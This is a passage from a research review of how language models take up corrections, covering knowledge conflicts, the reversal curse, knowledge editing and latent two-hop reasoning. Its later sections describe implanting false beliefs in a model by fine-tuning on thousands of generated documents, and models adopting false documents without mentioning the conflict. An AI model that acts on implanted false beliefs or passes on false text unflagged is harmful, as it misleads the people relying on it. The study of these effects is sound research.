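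Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first simulated a user who supplied the key fact behind every practice question that TeachMe got wrong. Accuracy on new questions rose on two sets of science questions, from 72.6% to 77.0% on OBQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz. Many of the new questions relied on the same key facts as the practice questions. When the model answered directly, without writing arguments, it scored 75.2% and 74.1%, only about two points below TeachMe with the user's facts.

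Eight of the researchers' colleagues taught TeachMe by correcting its answers to five questions. Its accuracy on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%. The users needed an average of 2.7 corrections or other actions per question, so a single fact was often not enough.

Most of the remaining errors occurred because TeachMe did not retrieve the fact it needed. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 questions that TeachMe still got wrong after the simulated teaching. In 27 cases the necessary fact was in memory but the search did not find it, in 12 the fact was not in memory, and in the other 11 TeachMe had the fact but still answered incorrectly. In a separate test, the search put the right fact among its top five results for only 51% of questions. Irrelevant results could also cause errors. When asked which animal breathes with gills, TeachMe changed its answer from salmon to penguins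 after retrieving a sentence about animals that navigate by magnetic patterns.

Changing the model's parameters would make the search unnecessary, but it raises the separate problem of whether a newly learned fact reaches its consequences.

### When the text contradicts the model's memory

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues tested the second condition directly in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name, date or number. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. A model that follows this passage should answer "Taiwan" when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

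They measured how often the model kept its original answer, as a share of the cases when it gave either the original or the substitute. If it gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 60 times and something else 20 times, this memorization ratio is 20/80, or 25%.

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models on real search queries, then tested them on the same or similar questions with altered passages. Larger models kept their original answers more often, with the ratio rising from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. But in their main experiments, the ratio was only 1.5% for questions whose answers had not appeared in the fine-tuning data. The models therefore mostly kept answers they had learned in fine-tuning, so the result is weaker evidence about facts from pre-training.

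Fine-tuning had also taught the models to rely less on passages. A search program chose the training passages, and many did not contain the answer, which rewarded the model for answering from memory. The ratio was higher when the training passages were less relevant. Adding altered passages to the training data reduced the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions and raised accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a similarly low ratio, below 3.6%, on the same set of questions for a model trained to read many passages at once.

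### How current models weigh text against memory

When a sentence in the prompt contradicts what a chatbot has learned, the chatbot now follows the sentence most of the time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, and gave them a sentence with a wrong answer. In one version, the sentence came just before the question. In another, the model answered first, and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

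| Model | Sentence before the question | After the model has answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

The middle column is closest to a user correcting a chatbot. Most models changed their answers less often on well-known facts. GPT-5.5, for instance, changed its answer in 95% of cases for the most obscure subjects and 71% for the best known. The models initially answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly. Many of the sentences therefore contradicted a wrong answer or a guess, where changing the answer is reasonable.

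These percentages also depend heavily on the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital. Changing only the form of the question, for example to an unfinished sentence that began with "Of course", changed how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points. All 31 models were more likely to follow the false claim when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the single statement.

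Larger models again relied more on memory, though not in every model family. Further training after pre-training had no consistent effect. On questions about capitals, one version of the Ministral 3 models used memory 41 points more often than the base version, and another used it 14 points less often. Fouilhé and colleagues also point out that a model may follow the text because it never stored the fact. Many of the small models could not name the author of any book, even when the prompt contained no false statement.

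Models may be hardest to correct on the facts that most need updating. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that how changeable or disputed a fact is predicts resistance to new text better than its popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found instead that popularity mattered, while the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry made no difference. His questions were mostly about stable facts, such as the director of a film, which may explain the disagreement.

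### Reasoning from a statement the model rejects

A model can accept a correction just by repeating it. To fix later errors, the model has to draw conclusions from the correction, which is harder. Yamin and colleagues give the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

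They tested this with causes and effects. In one example, the model has to assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then decide whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing on these questions. Fine-tuning GPT-4o helped only slightly, although it had helped a lot on questions whose premises did not contradict the model's memory, like the one about Timmy's vegetables.

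Yamin and colleagues also trained small transformers on an artificial set of facts. When fine-tuned on questions with a changed fact, the models first learned to repeat the last name in that fact. This works for the Eiffel Tower question, where the answer is Italy. It fails if the changed fact is instead that New York is in Canada, and the models never learned to reliably ignore such irrelevant changes. When pre-training included the same kind of question, the models came close to 100% accuracy on every type. A transformer can therefore learn to override one fact and keep the others, but fine-tuning may come too late to teach this.

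People also have trouble reasoning from premises they do not believe. Given the premises that all students read and that some people who read are professors, most people see that it does not follow that some students are professors. They are much more likely to accept the same argument with "write essays" in place of "are professors", because the conclusion is believable. Psychologists call this a content effect.

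In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) compared people with five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2, on three tasks:

- **Simple inferences.** Participants had to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Neither people nor models were significantly less accurate when the premise was false.
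- **Syllogisms.** These are arguments with two premises, like the one about students. People and all five models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. Most often, they went wrong by accepting an invalid argument with a believable conclusion.
- **Testing a rule.** Participants chose which two of four cards to turn over to check a rule. People and three of the models did significantly better with a realistic rule, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol, than with an arbitrary one about letters and numbers.

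The effect was larger on the harder tasks. A model might therefore correctly draw an immediate conclusion from an implausible correction but make mistakes when the argument is longer.

In the best recent models, content effects on syllogisms have almost disappeared. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares 14 models on arguments where logic and belief agree and arguments where they conflict. The gap in accuracy was under 2 points for the best models and up to 46.9 points for weaker ones. In *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), a Japanese test of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, GPT-4o scored about 80%, while the reasoning models Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-mini scored about 99% or more. Because these arguments are valid, a model that tends to accept any argument would also do well. The competition described in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026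 Task 11* (2026) avoids this problem by including invalid arguments and lowering a system's score if its accuracy depends on validity or plausibility.

These high scores are consistent with GPT-5's poor results on the cactus questions. A syllogism states all its premises, so a model can answer it without using facts it learned in training. After a correction, the model has to avoid using one of those facts but still use others.

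### When the correction is false

Talmor and colleagues warned that users might teach a model false facts and rules, and that someone would have to check what users add. Their model showed the risk when it counted false band members as readily as real ones. Training a model to follow its input, as Longpre and colleagues did, probably increases that risk. Before that training, their model often rejected absurd substitutions, such as a word in place of a number.

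*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) measured how current models handle false documents on subjects they know. It used 86 questions about health, psychology and economics that five models each answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. Another model then wrote documents supporting a wrong answer. The five models usually adopted the wrong answer, so ignorance cannot be the main reason they follow false text. Across these questions and two older tests, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict.

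Luo and colleagues also asked the models to use such documents in realistic tasks, like drafting a leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to notice. The models themselves, not experts, rated how plausible the claims were.

In the multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned a conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave with their answer. Chat programs often hide the reasoning, so a user may not learn that the model found a conflict. Every model was more likely to keep the right answer when its explanation mentioned the conflict.

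An instruction can make a model more sceptical, as the last column of Jeripity Venkata's table shows, but a model that relies on its own knowledge will also reject true corrections. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that making models rely more on their input helps in some tasks and hurts in others. A model can avoid choosing between its own knowledge and the user's claim by telling the user that it disagrees. In Luo and colleagues' realistic tasks, GPT-5.4 usually did what the user asked and corrected the false claim more often than the other models. Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse the task.

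A false correction does more damage in a system like TeachMe, because it stays in memory and can affect later answers. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues assumed a single user and tested memories of up to about 2,000 facts. They left open how to handle contradictions between users in a larger memory.

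## Does a fact learned in training reach its consequences?

Developers could train a model on a user's correction instead of storing it in a memory like TeachMe's. But the correction would be of limited use if it changed the answer to only one question.

Suppose training teaches a model a fact P, and P implies a conclusion Q, alone or together with facts the model already knows. In most experiments, the model's answer about Q hardly changes. Models draw the same conclusions much more reliably when P is in the prompt. Training works better when it also includes the conclusions, or thousands of varied documents that treat P as true.

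### A premise learned during pre-training

Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2021), in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, tested whether BERT learns to draw conclusions from its training text. They pre-trained their own copy of BERT for a million steps and saved 20 versions along the way. Talmor and colleagues' dataset supplied 711 sets of three statements, such as "A bird can fly", "A robin is a bird" and "A robin can fly".

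They then gave each saved version one more training step, on an ordinary batch of 256 sentences in which they had replaced 20 with premises like "A bird can fly". They measured how much this step raised the probability of "fly" in "A robin can ___", using the formula

log *p*(after the step) − log *p*(before the step)

A rise from 10% to 12%, for example, counts as log 1.2, or about 0.18. A training step can make many words slightly more probable, so the researchers compared each result with a control, such as a property of fish. If BERT were learning the rule about classes, "fly" should gain more than the control, and the gap should widen during pre-training.

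The correct property's lead over the control did not grow, and by the end of pre-training the correct property gained no more than the control. The training step did make the premise more probable, so BERT had learned something from it. Porada and colleagues conclude that BERT acquires such knowledge from words that occur together, not by inference. They also found that training on "A bird can fly" raised the probability of "A robin is a fish" more than that of "A robin is a bird". This second finding matters less, because the premise does not imply that robins are birds.

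The same BERT, fine-tuned on Talmor and colleagues' questions, scored 89% with the class facts left out. It could therefore combine a class it had learned earlier with a rule in its input, but a training step on the rule did not have the same effect. The test was demanding, because one step is very little training and BERT could already predict many of the conclusions. Sobotka and colleagues used invented entities and found that a new property of one entity did spread to its nearest relative.

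### The reversal curse

Some conclusions follow from a single fact. If Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film, then the director of that film is Daphne Barrington. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on the first statement could not produce the second.

They invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on one-sentence descriptions of them. The name always came first for 30 celebrities, and the description always came first for another 30. A third group appeared in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be reversed. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, on new questions.

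| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly. On the reverse questions, the model showed no sign of even partial learning. Given a description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset. This held in all 12 training runs checked, with models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Neither a larger dataset nor a question-and-answer format helped.

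When Berglund and colleagues put the sentence in the prompt instead, even the smallest model answered at least 96.7% of the reverse questions correctly. GPT-3 could therefore perform the inference but did not apply it to what it had learned in fine-tuning.

They also looked for the effect in facts from pre-training. GPT-4 could name the parents of well-known celebrities 79% of the time. Given the name of one of these parents, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its later training may have made it less likely to identify private individuals. Llama models without such later training showed the same pattern.

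Not every sentence can be reversed. For example, "a robin is a bird" does not imply that a bird is a robin. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by pairs of inverse relations, such as "husband of" and "wife of", rather than by swapping the two names. The statements about invented celebrities can be reversed because each description fits only one person.

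### Why the order matters

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is how training adjusts the parameters. When a model trains on a sentence that begins with Daphne Barrington's name, it learns to predict the description from the name. It never has to predict the name from the description, so the name does not become more probable when the description comes first. Putting the sentence in the prompt probably avoids this problem because the question comes after it, so attention can draw on both the name and the description.

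If this is right, models that learn to predict words from the text on both sides should do better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A fine-tuning method based on the same idea raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what such training changes. On the celebrity test, BERT scored 86.4% after training on sentences with hidden words. Gemma 3, a newer 4-billion-parameter model that processes text from left to right, scored close to 0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 45.0% when each training example also contained a copy of the sentence with words hidden. But both models scored 0% when the training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for.

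The models' internal activity also suggests that they had not learned to reverse facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. In Gemma, a simple classifier given the change in activity between two facts could not tell whether the second was the reverse of the first or an unrelated fact. The models seem to have stored each direction as a separate fact, although the analysis could have missed a more complicated link between them.

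Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, supplied the missing direction by training on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with names left intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to avoid reversed data by adding sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob".

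They proved that this can work in a transformer with one layer. A simplified version with one couple conveys the idea. Imagine that the network stores a score for each pair of names, and that training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a score of 1 for going from Alice to Bob. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, favours the table of scores with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of complexity. With only one requirement, it leaves the other scores at 0, including the one from Bob to Alice. The added sentences also require a score of 1 from each name to itself:

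| | Answer: Alice | Answer: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Question about Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Question about Bob | *x* | 1 |

The nuclear norm is now about 2.24 if *x* is 0 but 2 if *x* is 1, because setting *x* to 1 makes the two rows identical. The simplest table therefore includes the reverse fact.

In a pre-trained Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy on reverse questions from 0% to about 50%. Accuracy was almost perfect when the "names" were one-token numbers, but only 10% for names of three tokens. The wording also mattered. "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help, but "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" did. The second sentence teaches the model to answer "Alice" to a question about a wife, which comes close to training on the reverse fact.

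### Editing one fact

Knowledge editing changes a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, ideally without affecting unrelated answers. The ROME method changes one feed-forward layer that it identifies as storing the fact. MEMIT extends this to many facts and several layers. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning update into a more precise one.

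An edit to one fact should also change the answers that depend on it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes ripple effects. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows an edited GPT-2's accuracy on four of their six tests. They counted only successful edits and, as far as possible, only questions that the model could answer before the edit.

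| What the test checks | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Nicholas's sibling is Prince | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Other routes to the edited fact | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Facts that should stay the same | Prince's mother | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

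The first example is a reversal. The last row shows that the edits also damaged facts that should not have changed. When a question used another name for the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson, the methods did much better, with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every setting.

When an edit fails to spread to related facts, the model doesn't always give the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from a LLaMA model edited with ROME. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases, declined to answer in 45% (for example, by writing "unknown"), and named something else or produced unrelated text in the rest.

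They also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing any parameters. This beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. But even with the fact in the prompt, GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of a sample of questions about logical consequences.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edits with questions of two to four hops. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British Prime Minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. The table gives results for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on invented changes to facts.

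| Method | Recalls the edited fact | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop questions with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the original questions although it knew every fact they required, so editing does not explain the whole failure. Detkov and colleagues found the same difficulty with remembered facts in much larger models. But GPT-J's accuracy fell further, to 7.0%, after MEMIT's edits, which shows that the edited facts were harder to use than facts from pre-training. Writing out the reasoning steps helped more when the edits were real changes of office-holders. With those steps, MEND reached 38.2%, compared with 46.8% for the unedited model on the old facts.

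Zhong and colleagues got better results by leaving the model's parameters unchanged and storing the edits as text, much as TeachMe does with corrections. Their system, MeLLo, has the model split a question into smaller ones and answer them in turn. MeLLo searches for a stored edit that contradicts each answer. With GPT-J, accuracy on questions about the invented changes fell from 38.9% when the memory held the edits for one question to 14.2% when it held those for 3,000.

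### The same facts in the prompt and in training

Comparisons between prompting and training can be unfair, because the prompt usually contains only the fact the question needs. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a training dataset with putting all or a large part of that dataset in its prompt.

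The model answered nearly all of Berglund and colleagues' reverse questions about celebrities correctly when the facts were in the prompt. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero, even though it only had to choose among four names. It always chose names it had been trained to give as answers.

They also built a family tree of 110 categories with nonsense names. "Gruds" correspond to dogs, "abmes" to mammals, and "rony" means warm-blooded. If gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, then gruds are rony. Putting the facts in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning, both on reversals and on two-step inferences like this one, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals here, possibly because the model could infer the answer from related facts. Knowing that eagles have wings, for instance, makes it easier to guess that eagles are birds.

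The hardest test resembled the whale question most closely. The dataset stated only which broader class a category belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else about it. On this test, even the prompt was barely better than fine-tuning. The nonsense words may be partly responsible, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the model worse at using a long prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to reason from a prompt to improve its training data. They had a language model rephrase and reverse each sentence, and work out what each document implied when combined with the others. They then fine-tuned on the original data and these inferences together. This model did much better than one fine-tuned on the original data alone, and often better than one with the data in its prompt.

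This remedy is practical, but it relies on a model drawing the conclusions from a prompt first, so that training can teach them directly. The trained model may still be unable to infer a conclusion that nobody generated beforehand. The experiments also used only two sizes of one model, and the smaller one sometimes did worse with the data in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Training on thousands of documents

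In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence that a trained fact can reach distant consequences. They taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, a language model described a world in which the fact was true, then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

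The test tasks did not mention the false fact. Llama had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. The false fact usually influenced the answers, unless it contradicted basic knowledge. AlphaEdit, a newer editing method, largely failed the same tests. Fine-tuning on paraphrases of the description worked less well than fine-tuning on the documents, which suggests that varied training text helps.

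These results do not fully contradict the earlier ones. The descriptions included some of each fact's implications, so the documents may have taught some conclusions directly. The tasks also let Llama write at length, so it could state the false fact before using it, whereas Berglund and colleagues' questions required a name straight away.

Models given a convincing prompt applied the false facts to related tasks about as well as models trained on the documents. But the prompted model often gave up the false fact when another model argued against it, while the trained one usually defended it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the two approaches by training a model to treat any facts listed in its prompt as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still gave up the facts under repeated objections more easily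 than models trained on documents about a single fact.

Beliefs that contradict basic knowledge remained fragile even after training on documents. A Llama model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

Recent comparisons of training methods still find that models generalise poorly from new facts. In *MedKIT* (2026), every method did worse as the tasks moved further from the wording of the update. Putting the relevant evidence in the prompt raised accuracy by 20 to 50 points, so the tasks were not too hard. Local edits to the parameters generalised less well than methods that integrated an update more broadly.

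Two other studies suggest why the same training can succeed for one fact and fail for another. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that models trained identically on new facts can differ in their ability to recall them, depending on the forms of question they had practised earlier. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports that new relations built on a fact the model already knew generalised better when a simple linear formula could extract that fact from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Whether the formula could do this predicted generalisation better than whether the model could recall the fact when asked.

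## Can a model chain two remembered facts without writing anything down?

Questions such as "Who is the spouse of the singer of Imagine?" require a model to chain two remembered facts. Models of 2022 to 2024 often failed to answer them immediately even when they had learned both facts. The best models of 2026 answer many such questions and some that require more than two facts. But when researchers taught models two new facts separately through fine-tuning, the models could not combine them at all.

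The skill is also hard to measure. If "Imagine" and Yoko Ono often appear together in the training text, a model can answer correctly without identifying John Lennon.

### The compositionality gap

A wrong answer to a two-hop question may only mean that the model lacks one of the facts. To set such cases aside, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022. It covers only questions for which the model answers both single-hop questions correctly:

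compositionality gap = (both single-hop answers right, two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (both single-hop answers right)

Suppose we test a small model on 1,000 two-hop questions. It has learned both facts needed for 500 of them and answers 300 of those correctly, so its gap is 200/500, or 40%. A larger model has learned both facts for 800 of the questions and answers 480 of those correctly. Its gap is also 40% (320/800), even though it answers 180 more questions correctly.

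Press and colleagues found that larger GPT-3 models recalled more single facts, but their accuracy on two-hop questions rose more slowly, so the gap did not shrink.

Size made more difference in later models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports a gap of 72% for Llama 3 at 1 billion parameters and 39% at 405 billion. For OLMo 2 models, the gap fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. The improvement slowed as the models grew, and Llama 3 did no better at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%.

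These figures are not directly comparable with those of 2022 because the tests differed. Press and colleagues asked ordinary questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave each model ten examples of a task and then a bare input, such as a book title, to which it had to reply with the author's birth year. Two of the four tasks behind these averages did not involve facts about the world. One was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, and the other was to add 100 to a number and double the result. The gap also varied widely by task, from 20% to 100% for a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters over a wider set of 18 tasks.

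The gap also counts every correct two-hop answer as a success, however the model reached it. Khandelwal and Pavlick translated the 3-billion-parameter model's internal activity into words, layer by layer. When the model correctly gave the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite usually appeared first, but they found no trace of a film's director when it correctly gave the director's birth year.

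### Looking for the two hops inside a model

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each hop separately in three Llama 2 models. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

To detect the first hop, the researchers took the list of numbers that a given layer had computed at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". They applied the operation that normally turns the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token, which gave a score for how strongly that layer favored "Stevie". They then compared this score with the one they got after changing the song to "Thriller" or "the singer" to "a plagiarist". If the model has worked out who sings "Superstition", the original wording should give "Stevie" a higher score.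 If the wording made no difference, the original would score higher half the time.

The test for the second hop asks whether the model uses the bridge entity once it has it. Yang and colleagues shifted the same list of numbers slightly in the direction that raises the score for "Stevie" fastest. They checked whether the model's prediction then moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If *p*₂ and *p*₁ are the model's next-token probabilities for the two-hop and the one-hop prompt, their similarity is

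−½ *H*(*p*₂, *p*₁) − ½ *H*(*p*₁, *p*₂)

where *H* is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. The formula does not include the correct answer. A model that is wrong about Wonder's mother can still pass, as long as it gives the same wrong name both times.

The table shows how often each test succeeded, as a percentage of prompts, in the layer with the strongest effect.

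| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another song | 71 | 72 | 78 | 50 |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 63 | 64 | 76 | 50 |
| Second hop | 64 | 65 | 61 | 50 |

The evidence for the first hop is stronger and grows with model size, while the evidence for the second hop does not grow. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could be why the gap Press and colleagues found did not shrink, because a larger model gets better at identifying Stevie Wonder but no better at using that answer to find his mother.

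In the smallest model, both tests succeeded for up to 46% of prompts. Yang and colleagues compare this with the 25% expected if each test succeeded at random. But two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed for about 45% of prompts, so the joint figure adds almost nothing to the evidence for each hop.

The results are more convincing for some types of question. For 12 of the 52 types, the largest model passed both tests in more than 64% of prompts. On questions about the national anthem of the country led by a certain president, one of the most consistent types, the three models passed both tests in 66–82% of prompts. The method may also miss some reasoning, since it examines one layer at a time and a model could spread a hop over several layers.

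### Questions that a model can answer without the bridge

To answer "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?", a model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted that year's Games. But Johansson is an American actress, and many texts mention her together with the United States, so a model could give the right answer without recalling either fact. It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

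In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), Yang, Kassner and colleagues used this example to explain why they built a filtered test. They removed questions that a model might guess and questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. Of the remaining questions for which a model knew both facts, the best models answered about 80% correctly when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. These results correspond to compositionality gaps of about 20% and 95%.

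A model's average score on two-hop questions therefore depends heavily on what the questions are about. The good results for countries also fit the earlier study. Its anthem question, which goes through a country, gave some of the clearest signs of both hops.

No filter of this kind can be complete, because most developers do not publish their training text. It can also remove too much, since a model that has seen Johansson and the United States in the same document may still have used 1984 to reach the answer. Using invented facts avoids both problems.

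### Teaching a model two new facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of linked facts. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o, on single-hop questions about all 693 pairs. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also contained the two-hop question, both with written steps and with an immediate answer, so training rewarded the general skill of chaining two facts. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs. Each training question appeared in 30 wordings, which makes 68,580 training examples.

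The models learned the single facts almost perfectly. They also answered most of the new two-hop questions correctly when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Llama and Qwen, the models whose probabilities Balesni and colleagues could examine, gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question, so the models had not even partly learned to make the connection.

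One possible explanation is that the network stores the facts in the wrong order. Layers run in sequence, so if Russ's marriage is stored in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, the model retrieves Hay's name too late to look up the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues point out that this can't be the only problem. If facts ended up in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy would be about 50%.

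They tested the idea anyway by training only the early layers on the marriages and only the middle layers on the birthplaces. They then trained all layers on two-hop questions. The right answers became slightly more probable, but accuracy on immediate answers did not improve.

They also tried to make the model think of Hay when it reads "Russ's spouse". Ordinary training rewards only the final answer, so it does not matter whether the model got there through the bridge entity or memorised the answer. Balesni and colleagues added a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

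*L* = *L*(answer) + *c* × *L*(bridge)

The new term is large when the model's internal activity at the end of "Russ's spouse" does not point to Hay, and *c* sets the term's weight. The model learned to produce the bridge entity for the questions it trained on but not for new ones, and its accuracy stayed at chance. Because the model rarely found the right person on the test questions, this result leaves open whether it could have finished the chain if it had.

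### When new facts do combine

Llama did answer some two-hop questions correctly when Balesni and colleagues changed how it received the facts. In one version, they always put both facts about Russ and Hay in the same training document. In another, they skipped fine-tuning and gave the facts for the question in the prompt, mixed in random order with those for ten unrelated pairs.

The prompt result agrees with other evidence that models combine stated facts more easily than remembered ones. The same-document result is harder to interpret. As Balesni and colleagues note, when a document mentions Russ first and Showing later, training makes Russ's name a direct clue to the city. The model might then answer without going through Hay. The filtered test with the Olympics question was designed to exclude this kind of association.

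The strongest evidence for two-hop reasoning comes from combining a new fact with an old one. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favourite language. To answer "Martin Odersky", Llama had to use what it had learned about Scala in pre-training. Nadia is an invented person, so no earlier text could have linked her to Odersky, and Llama could not rely on a memorised link between them.

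They repeated this with 17 sets of new facts and 63 types of question. Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. It immediately gave the correct answer to about 20% of the two-hop questions, which is clearly above chance but roughly a third of the 65% it would have scored if it had combined its facts perfectly.

The result suggests that even a fairly small model can sometimes connect a correction it was trained on with what it had learned earlier, without writing out any steps.

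Balesni and colleagues attribute the failures to the two roles that the bridge entity has to play. When the model learns whom Russ married, it learns to produce Hay as an answer. When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to start from Hay's name in the input. To answer a two-hop question, the model has to use its representation of Hay as an answer in place of its representation of Hay as an input, and the two may not match. Writing "Hay" solves the problem because the name then becomes part of the input.

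This hypothesis explains the failure with two new facts, but it does not by itself explain why Scala works as a bridge. Balesni and colleagues found that result surprising, and had ruled out differences in the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases as the cause. Pre-training may have given Llama a representation of Scala that works in both roles, since the word occurs in so many contexts, but they did not test this.

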